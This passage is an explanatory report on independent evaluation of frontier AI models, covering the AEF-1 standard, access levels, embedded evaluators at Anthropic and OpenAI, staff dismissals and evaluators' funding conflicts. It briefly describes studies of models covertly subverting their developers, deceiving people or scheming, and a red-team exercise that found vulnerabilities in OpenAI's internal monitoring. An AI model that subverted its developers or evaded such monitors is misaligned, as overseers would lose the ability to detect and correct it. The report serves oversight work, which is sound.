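Because terms varied so much between engagements, evaluators tried to agree on minimum terms. They formed the AI Evaluator Forum, which the nonprofit research lab Transluce launched at an event in San Diego. The event's announcement, Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, describes the group as a network of independent evaluation organisations working in the public interest. The forum's standard, AEF-1, dates from December 2025 and sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations.

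AEF-1 requires that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the subject of the evaluation. According to Adan and colleagues, this means at least being able to send the model open-ended queries, and ideally having access to its internals. Evaluators also need time and computing power to explore and repeat tests, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of their work. The standard recommends giving them relevant background, such as the model's system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives it), information about training, the company's internal results and known weaknesses. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, the evaluator should be able to as well.

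SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has explained how it applies the rules on conflicts of interest. It asks some companies to cover its costs but never accepts money that depends on the results. It discloses in each public report whether it received funding, and it gives no developer organisational or financial control over its work. It also discloses other potential conflicts. It commits to saying publicly when its access was too limited to judge some aspect of a model.

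A shared standard should also save time, because the two sides no longer have to negotiate every term from scratch. But AEF-1 works best for judging an evaluation that someone has already arranged. Adan and colleagues point out that it presupposes an evaluator with enough access to assess, and it cannot make a company issue an invitation. Real terms can also be far from what evaluators prefer. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information, which was much broader than SecureBio's practice allows.

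### What the access studies recommend

Charnock and colleagues propose three standard access levels, so that companies and evaluators can describe an arrangement in a few words. Access Level 1 combines black-box access with basic information and suits minor updates or low-risk models. Level 2 adds grey-box access and more detail about internal tests, for models with significant jumps in capability. Level 3 adds white-box access and comprehensive information, for cases such as when a release decision depends on the results.

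Charnock and colleagues assume at least 20 business days for all three levels, so the week allowed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would not have met even the lowest. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol roughly matches the model access in Level 1. Charnock and colleagues consider Level 2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies, several of which have offered parts of it before. The researchers relied on public information, so companies may have granted more access than they disclosed.

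The main objection to deeper access is security. Token probabilities, for instance, can help an outsider work out details of a model's size and architecture. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) identified seven categories of risk, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that lasts longer than it should. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Their matrix rates the severity of each risk for six types of access, from simple queries to use of the company's computing infrastructure.

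Hurel and colleagues recommend matching security precautions to the level of access an evaluator receives. They call for shared names for those levels, common security standards and regular revision as threats change. They assign each precaution to the developer, the evaluator or both, and favour familiar measures such as giving evaluators only the access a task requires and ending it on a fixed date. Google supported the project and staff from frontier companies joined the workshops, which may have drawn more attention to the companies' concerns. Those concerns do have some basis, since in 2026 attackers stole a METR API key for public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

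Both studies conclude that existing safeguards can make deeper access reasonably safe. Charnock and colleagues point to interfaces that let evaluators use grey-box or white-box tools while the model stays on the company's servers. Security is therefore a better reason to control how evaluators work than to restrict them to black-box tests.

### Whom the evaluations serve

Some critics think the main problem is that invited evaluations mostly benefit the companies, and that better access would not solve it. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, observes that an alarming result can be good publicity, because a model capable of sophisticated scheming or hacking also sounds like an impressive product. Developers can encourage such results by choosing which evaluators to admit and which findings to feature in a system card. Evaluators have a reason to cooperate, since dramatic results attract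 media attention.

Leicht's more serious worry is that policymakers get more used to ignoring evaluations each time a company publishes a concerning result and releases the model anyway without anything obviously terrible happening. If the results show serious present danger, evaluators should call for the release to stop. If they only show where the technology is heading, presenting them as alarming uses up credibility that evaluators will need later. Leicht wants evaluations to lead to a clear recommendation, which could come from the evaluators or someone else and could range from unrestricted release to no release.

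Other critics object to outside evaluation altogether because it lets development continue until somebody demonstrates a danger. They argue that companies building a potentially catastrophic technology should have to show that it is safe. They also argue that an evaluator that depends on a company for access will hesitate to oppose it, and that the public may take the evaluator's silence as reassurance. They knew of no case in which an outside evaluation had forced a company to block or delay a model.

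METR answers, in part, that it never claimed to provide oversight. Its first priority was to develop the science of evaluation, so that governments, companies or other auditors could use the methods. Defenders of evaluation add that lawmakers will find it easier to require a test that already exists and that people know how to run. METR also regards each engagement as a precedent for the next. Its terms did improve between 2023, when it had no right to disclose anything, and 2026, when four companies gave up the right to approve its report.

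The reply is weaker on dependence, where METR's disclosures support the critics. METR has admitted leaving out some unflattering claims and letting the relationship influence how it handled redactions. But invited evaluators have also published findings that were inconvenient for the companies that invited them. METR said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and SecureBio reported GPT-5.6 Sol's low refusal rate for dangerous biology prompts. METR's verdicts on whether a model has reached a threshold, or whether a company's argument is sound, also come close to the clear conclusions that Leicht asks for, although the companies can disregard them.

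## Evaluators placed inside the companies

An embedded evaluator's staff work inside the AI company and use its internal systems, so they can follow a model through training and question the people who build it. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from records the company supplied. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded teams. By the end of November the two companies had announced six arrangements with five organisations, on very different terms.

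### Two pledges, a letter and an accord

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Amodei proposed, as a first step, that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of the models and of the processes that train them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately, whatever its competitors did.

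The rest of the plan depends on placing evaluators inside the companies, because companies are unlikely to slow down together unless each can tell whether the others are keeping their word. Embedded evaluators could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", a phrase quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Amodei also conceded a weakness in Anthropic's own safety documents, which run to hundreds of pages. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes his admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

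Sam Altman endorsed the idea the same day. He said OpenAI would also adopt evaluators with employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei wanted evaluators to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said a few days later that they should have "editorial independence".

On 18 September Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting group Accenture. The same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's three minimum conditions: the evaluator should not be owned or governed by frontier companies, have other significant commercial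 business with them, or accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings. The letter also called for evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. By mid-October it had more than 200 signatures.

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI then signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the wording. Each company agreed to monitor its models with internal controls and to have an internal team confirm that the controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator would also assess the controls, and a committee of independent directors would receive all the reports.

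The accord created no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also named no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted, and left the companies to work out standards among themselves. It brought in companies that had made no pledge of their own, but its commitments fell short of what Amodei and Altman had promised. A company could meet the outside-evaluator commitment with a confidential audit delivered to its board, without hosting evaluators in its offices or letting them publish their findings.

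### Who edits the report

The pledges left open what would happen when an evaluator wanted to publish something the company considered secret. Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, found that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, about three weeks after their leaders had promised the opposite. One person familiar with the talks said that by 8 October Anthropic's position towards some evaluators appeared to have changed.

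The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets, or that evaluators would take what they learned to a rival. The negotiators discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams at work, and barring a team at one company from working at another at the same time. But the same facts can be both commercially valuable and relevant to safety. For example, a company's training method may explain why its model deceives people, and competitors may also want to copy that method.

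Anthropic responded that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

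Reuters relied on unnamed sources for where the talks stood, but the companies' answers support much of its account. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over whole reports, but its denial did not rule out extensive cuts to them. Reuters had also seen an existing contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the company's consent.

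On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that evaluators be able to tell readers about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms with METR the next day.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. The METR employees may not access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

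Anthropic excludes the architecture because it fears leaks, as METR also works with other companies. Clubic reports that when an assessment really needs this information, Anthropic will generally try to share it after internal approval. The embedded team also works behind a barrier inside METR, so colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

METR can publish its views on Anthropic's level of risk, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can demand redactions only in what it calls "narrow and predefined" categories, a phrase that Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives in Spanish. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the missing material. These terms are better than those of METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks earlier.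 Anthropic could review and edit the summary of that evaluation, although METR approved the final text.

METR is alone in the highest of three tiers:

- **Tier 1:** The evaluator investigates a narrow question with whatever access Anthropic grants, and needs approval to publish.
- **Tier 2:** The evaluator receives more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge.
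- **Tier 3:** The evaluator has similar publication rights to those in tier 2, plus access like an employee's.

SecureBio is in tier 1. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will then consider giving it more access and wider publication rights. Newer partners start with less of both while Anthropic finds out whether they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources.

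Some caution about an untested partner is reasonable, since a leak could help people build weapons. But a company can protect secrets by limiting redactions to fixed categories, as METR's terms do. Tier 1's approval rule also lets Anthropic hold back a report it dislikes, and an evaluator hoping for promotion has a reason to avoid writing one.

METR has published several pieces on Anthropic since the announcement, including reviews of two parts of the August risk report and an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's list of publications does not attribute any of these to the embedded team, so they are only indirect evidence of how the new terms work.

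### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It promised the assessors "deep access" and said, in an announcement quoted by ITPro, that they would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". The work is divided by subject, and OpenAI agreed a scope with each assessor beforehand. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the announcements at length.

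Apollo will send six people for four months to look for subversion, which means a model covertly working against its developers' intentions. They will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, which will also list the questions it could not assess.

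METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can choose what to investigate in the run and may sample intermediate versions of the model. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. The two have also agreed in principle on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope. The assessment would follow a three-week exercise, published in October, in which, according to METR, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

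Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after the main training. It cannot tell the public about results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both sides plan another assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results influence decisions to release a model.

Goodfire's staff will study models' internal activity to monitor and debug training. This white-box access is an advance, since outside evaluators seem to have lacked it at the start of the year. It is less clear that the work counts as evaluation, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the results to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked like contract work, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion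 and that Goodfire had declined.

Apollo's announcement also describes an unusual rule under which Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this if it has seen logs that show the gap. If it has not seen the logs, OpenAI must first confirm the engineer's statement. If OpenAI declines, readers can learn that Apollo was unable to use some relevant information, but not that the system was off. The rule has a sensible purpose, because an employee may be mistaken and a formal statement commits the company to an answer. However, it most restricts the use of testimony that contradicts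 the company and has no written record to support it, which is much of what an evaluator might hope to get from talking to staff.

The table compares the six arrangements. A dash marks a term missing from the accounts named above.

| Evaluator | Who pays | People | Duration | Access | What it may publish | What the company may remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | – | Spending planned over five years | Announced as comparable to an employee's; so far more limited than METR's | Anthropic reserves approval over reports by new evaluators | Covered by its right of approval |
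| METR at Anthropic | METR | 6 | Pledged as ongoing | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams, except customer data, privileged material and architecture | Findings on risk, incidents and practices, with no veto | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may challenge the cuts publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI | – | 6 | 4 months | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports; employees' statements need attestation or independent proof | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
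| METR at OpenAI | METR, which takes no fee for evaluations | – | – | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | – | Confidential information, under OpenAI's standard practice |
| Transluce at OpenAI | – | – | 6 weeks; about 8 more intended in 2027 | Selected models, alignment tests and safety case documents | Nothing on models used only internally | Confidential information, under OpenAI's standard practice |
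| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | – | – | Models' internal activity during training | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds | Confidential information, under OpenAI's standard practice |

OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors cannot use Slack, where much of a company's everyday discussion happens, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. It may also restrict access for security or technical reasons or to protect intellectual property, according to the Russian technology site The Geek. None of the four projects is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety practices, which was the main job Amodei gave to embedded evaluators.

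OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and says they support its commitments under the White House accord. Those commitments are much easier to meet than a standard of employee-like access. Mowshowitz still welcomed the pilots because the partners are credible, the questions are worth investigating and no law forced OpenAI to invite anyone. Apollo's project could produce evidence that nobody outside OpenAI has had. But a four-month study of one question is more like a long invited evaluation than like the permanent team that Altman endorsed.

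### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 1 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three people for mishandling "sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reported that the alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The Wall Street Journal named the three as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, all of whom worked on safety or alignment.

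Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face investigation. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* noted that the first reports did not identify the allegedly leaked information or the organisation that received it, and did not connect the dismissals to that investigation.

Korbak and Balesni both believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. All three also wrote an open letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, asking the company to protect open discussion of safety and preserve its ability to monitor advanced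 models.

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described. They said that the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns and that OpenAI never dismisses employees for raising concerns. They also said OpenAI was completing contracts with outside assessors, but declined to discuss individual cases. Financial Express reproduces their statement in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*.

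Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing what the three shared and what the rules allowed. OpenAI may have had good grounds, since any company needs to control who receives its secrets. But the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators, because staff who cannot see the evidence may decide it is safest to say very little. A written rule about what employees may tell an evaluator, with protection for those who follow it, would reduce that risk. The open letter of 18 September had asked for protection from retaliation two weeks before the dismissals.

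The three former employees later called the November agreements a retreat from Altman's pledge. In the week of the dismissal, Balesni had seen outside evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" The former employees are in a dispute with the company, so they are not neutral witnesses, but the published terms support their point about access.

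### Accenture and the letter's three conditions

Accenture's contract is the easiest to test against the open letter, because Anthropic announced it on the day the letter appeared.

Accenture meets the condition on ownership and governance. It is a large consulting company that bought Faculty this year. Nothing in the announcements indicates that Anthropic has a stake in either company or a say in how it is run.

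It does not meet the condition on other commercial business. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced an Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with a practice built around Claude and training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out the conflict with the letter. Accenture earns money by helping other businesses adopt Claude, so a finding that Claude is unsafe could hurt its sales as well as Anthropic's. Anthropic presents Accenture's experience of how businesses use AI as an advantage. That experience may well make Faculty's tests more realistic, but it would not remove the conflict.

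The condition on payment is harder to judge. Anthropic pays for the work directly, but the letter's objection is to payment that depends on the findings, and the announced terms include nothing of that kind. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand its capacity for such work, which is not a fee for a favourable report. Still, Accenture could lose future evaluation work, or part of its much larger Claude business, if it upset Anthropic, and a ban on contingent fees does not cover that pressure. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

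Accenture also fits poorly with the standard Anthropic published in October, which requires evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of the company they evaluate. Anthropic said the work was urgent enough to justify paying Accenture directly, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled funds or governments. The partnership is non-exclusive, so Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can hire other evaluators. This makes Accenture somewhat less dependent on one evaluation client, but the two companies still have their joint business.

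Faculty's access was also unsettled. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*, the September announcement described access "comparable to an employee's", with details still being worked out. In October Anthropic said that all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights, so its first named embedded evaluator started with less access than the announcement had suggested.

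METR is more financially independent because it uses its own funds for its work at Anthropic. David Sacks and other critics still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

### How far the comparison with bank examiners holds

Amodei's essay and Anthropic's October announcement compare embedded evaluators with the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic argues that a bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, so regulators put people inside to notice dangerous risk-taking before it harms the public. It acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect.

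The argument about information applies well to AI companies. Frontier companies know far more about their models than outsiders do, and much of what matters happens long before release. A team that stays at the company can watch decisions being made instead of reading the company's later explanations. It can also compare a published risk report with the underlying records and notice what the company left out, a weakness Amodei conceded in Anthropic's own reports.

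METR lacks a bank examiner's authority over the company it evaluates. US law lets federal regulators send examiners into a bank. The bank cannot choose them, refuse them or end the examination, and the regulator can order it to stop an unsafe practice. Anthropic invited METR, decided which subjects were off limits and could end the arrangement. METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything. Dismissing METR after such a public commitment would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection, but a company facing a very damaging report might accept the embarrassment.

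Unlike American bank examiners, whose reports are confidential, METR can publish its findings and complain about redactions. Publication is its main way to put pressure on the company, so limits on what it can publish matter more than they would for an examiner with legal powers. METR could also lose its access by publishing or complaining. It has already admitted that concern for good relations influenced how it handled the Hugging Face report, when it had only a few days of access to lose.

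The evaluation teams are also smaller than those that examine large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He noted that large banks have teams of resident examiners, who rotate, and decades of established procedure. A small team with an employee's access also receives an employee's volume of documents, and could spend most of its time keeping up with them. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so it could not place a bank-sized team at every frontier company even if they all asked. Six people can still investigate a few important questions well, provided they report clearly what they did not examine.

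A bank regulator can also compare what its examiners find at different banks. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but the barrier around its embedded team, which protects Anthropic's secrets, makes it harder for METR to use what it learns at one company to question the other.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) lists embedded evaluators among five elements of a proposed law for frontier AI. Legislation could stop a company from ending an inspection when it dislikes the results. Whether the evaluators resembled bank examiners would depend on who appointed them and whether anyone had to act on their findings.

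## Who pays the evaluators, and where their staff come from

METR pays for its own work at Anthropic, while Anthropic pays Accenture. Other evaluators rely on donations, company fees, free access to models, investors or industry funds. Each form of support gives its provider a different kind of influence.

### What 75 system cards show

The broadest evidence on who pays evaluators comes from *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026), a preliminary mapping of 75 public system cards. It traces each of the 519 evaluations cited in the cards to the organisation that did it and to that organisation's funders. Developers did 68% of the evaluations (about 353) in-house, and outsiders did the other 166 or so. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

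The researchers also found that funding was significantly more concentrated than it would be if funders picked evaluators at random. A small set of philanthropies, companies and governments recurred across the field. A change of priorities at one large funder could therefore hurt several evaluators at once, though the concentration doesn't show that funders shaped any result.

The study covers only disclosed funding, so it excludes payments that developers make to evaluators under confidential contracts. The number of evaluators with developer money may therefore be higher than reported. Undisclosed funding could make the true concentration figure higher or lower, depending on whether it came from many small donors or from the same large ones. Developers also write the system cards and choose which outside work to cite. The 68% is a share of evaluations, so a quick automated test counts as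 much as a trial that took weeks.

### Donations

Donors have most of their influence before any test begins. They decide which organisations can exist and, when they earmark a grant, what those organisations study.

METR's income has grown quickly. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to the CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva. That October, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for its part in Canary, a project with the research organisation RAND to build tests for dangerous capabilities. In August 2026, METR reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. Donors may pay these over several years, so the total is not directly comparable with the 2024 contributions. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubled the $71 million to get an annual figure of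 $142 million, which assumes that METR will raise the same amount every six months.

METR lists a wide range of supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI. The list gives no amounts, so readers cannot tell whether one or two donors provide most of the money.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that promotes outside audits of frontier companies, is much smaller. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that it had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, which would cover 14 staff and two years of operations. The target is equivalent to about $464,000 per employee per year, including all running costs. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, wrote in *The Launch of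 AVERI* that no donor provides a majority of the funding.

Some of AVERI's donors gain if audits become common, whatever the audits find. The AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer, writes standards that auditors could use to check companies. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, promotes a system of licensed evaluators and helped draft a federal bill to create one. These donors' money is therefore more likely to affect AVERI's policy advice than its view of a particular model.

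Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and runs benchmarks, depends far more on one donor than METR does. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists gifts of $70,000 or more. The gifts with published amounts total about $50.1 million since June 2022, and about $47.8 million (96%) came from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. The largest grant, $22.7 million, arrived in October 2026. Few evaluators publish enough detail to calculate this share, and Epoch looks more dependent than METR partly because it discloses more.

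Donations can also stop suddenly. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, from the unsigned newsletter itbb, reports from tax filings that Redwood Research's annual revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and kept working by drawing on its reserves. The filings don't explain the fall. A donor may have left, or Redwood may have recorded a multi-year grant in a single year. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support too unpredictable and too small for the amount of evaluation that governments and the public now want.

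### Fees from the companies

A company that pays for an evaluation chooses the evaluator, helps set the question and decides whether to hire the evaluator again. Kalkar and colleagues argue that when companies can choose among evaluators, the evaluators have an incentive to be lenient to win repeat business. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who wrote a new state law on AI auditors, raised the same conflict of interest in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an evaluator worries about losing business after an unfavourable report.

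NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and the companies whose models they test. An accounting firm with thousands of clients can survive losing one, but an AI evaluator has only a handful of frontier companies to work for.

Prices are rarely public. Epoch AI names its larger clients, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and describes the projects, but not what each client paid. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that it doesn't subsidise its clients, and puts any profit into its public research. That gives it some reason to keep corporate clients even though most of its money comes from donors.

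### Free use of models

Evaluators that refuse fees usually still accept credits that let them run a company's models for free. METR used $400,000 worth of credits to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, equal to roughly 3% of all the contributions it received in 2024. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered credits to AVERI.

Credits are harder to misuse than cash because evaluators can't pay salaries with them. But the company controls how many tests an evaluator can afford to run. Charging evaluators full price would make them nominally more independent, but smaller groups could afford fewer tests. The European Union's code of practice calls for developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access, which makes that access less dependent on the company's goodwill.

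### Investors and industry funds

Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well models do industry-specific work, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. It had grown from eight employees to about 30 during the year. With venture capital, an evaluator can go for a while without depending on any one developer's fees, but investors expect growth and eventually a sale or a stock market listing. Developers are often the customers with the most money to spend on evaluation, and they may also be the most likely to buy an evaluator. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly been interested in buying Goodfire, one of its four outside assessors.

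Companies can also pay into a shared fund. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million to support independent research, including new evaluations. The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies. No single company picks the recipients of such a fund, which weakens the link between a payment and a particular result. The companies together can still influence its size and subjects, so it offers less protection against a bias they all share. The Tech Policy Press proposal would have frontier companies pool money specifically for independent assessments.

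### FrontierMath and the late disclosure

OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in November 2024. Epoch didn't mention the funding in its first paper about the benchmark. FrontierMath measures capability rather than safety, but it became the best-known example of an evaluator disclosing a developer's funding late.

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than about 2%. Around the same time Epoch revised its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support. The funding became widely known in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained online that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about it.

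Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, accepted that Epoch should have been more open, but said the contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions, apart from a set that Epoch held back for its own checks. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material.

Readers in November therefore did not know who had paid for the test, or that one of the companies being tested could see much of it. The company's access matters more for judging a score, because a developer that has the problems could tune a model to them, even without training on the exact answers. Nothing in Besiroglu's account suggested that OpenAI had done this, but outsiders had to rely on an unwritten promise. The mathematicians had a further complaint, because some might have declined to help if they had known who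 would get their work.

Epoch AI now promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, and says it seeks full editorial independence over anything it publishes. The dispute didn't end its work with OpenAI, which engaged it in 2026 to audit FrontierMath's data and build a verifier for a new set of open problems. Google DeepMind had Epoch test its AI mathematics assistant on FrontierMath the same year. Readers can now take into account the benchmark's history, which wasn't public when o3's score came out.

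### Former colleagues

Many evaluators used to work for the companies they now assess. METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI before founding AVERI. Miranda Bogen, a critic of the arrangement who studies AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit, led responsible AI strategy at Meta, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

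Experience inside a company is useful because someone who has trained a frontier model knows which records exist and which explanations sound wrong. AVERI takes donations from current and former employees below executive level for a related reason. Brundage told Kahn that these are people who "know where the bodies are buried". METR refuses such gifts, and its *Why donate?* extends the ban to donations made at an employee's direction. METR's rule is safer for an organisation that judges particular companies. AVERI mostly studies how audits should work, so taking these gifts is less risky for it, though its planned pilot audits would make it harder to decide whether to accept them.

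Kahn reports that AI companies often use lucrative offers to hire away people who could audit them. An evaluator who hopes for such an offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, and a list of donors would not show this incentive.

Former employees may also still own shares. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule barring people from evaluating a company in which they or a close relative directly hold equity. They would also bar evaluators from selling advice on how to fix the problems they find. METR's broader, less specific policy commits it to reducing conflicts of interest where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports on companies.

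A rule about personal shareholdings wouldn't cover an organisation's own investments. Epoch AI puts part of its funds into semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that if AI advances quickly, the gains will give it more money when its work matters most. These investments give Epoch a financial interest in the success of the industry it measures, although a benchmark score is unlikely to change the value of a diversified portfolio much.

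### Donors who own part of Anthropic

Some of the field's largest donors hold shares in a company it evaluates. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, is the main funder of Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz and Tuna moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, according to Forbes reporting summarised by Protos. Forbes later estimated the stake at no more than 0.8% of the company, which would be worth up to $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion.

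In a September 2026 post, the writer Kevin Bass alleged that this money supported METR and was the reason for its positive reviews of Anthropic. The post drew nearly 5 million views, and Protos repeated the allegation without checking it. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in the foundation and brought "no personal benefit". Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the shares had not gone to Coefficient Giving itself.

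The allegation is weak in METR's case. METR's published list of supporters doesn't include Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, although the list isn't complete. itbb found a grant of about $1.5 million to METR's predecessor in 2022, which is small compared with METR's current budget. METR's reviews of Anthropic have also been less positive than the post implied, since one found the company's evidence inadequate.

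Bass's concern applies better to Epoch AI, which gets most of its listed donations from Coefficient Giving and also tests Anthropic's models. Moskovitz's reply covers personal profit, but not whether the foundation will have more to give away if Anthropic does well, which would indirectly benefit the groups it supports. No public evidence shows that this has affected a finding.

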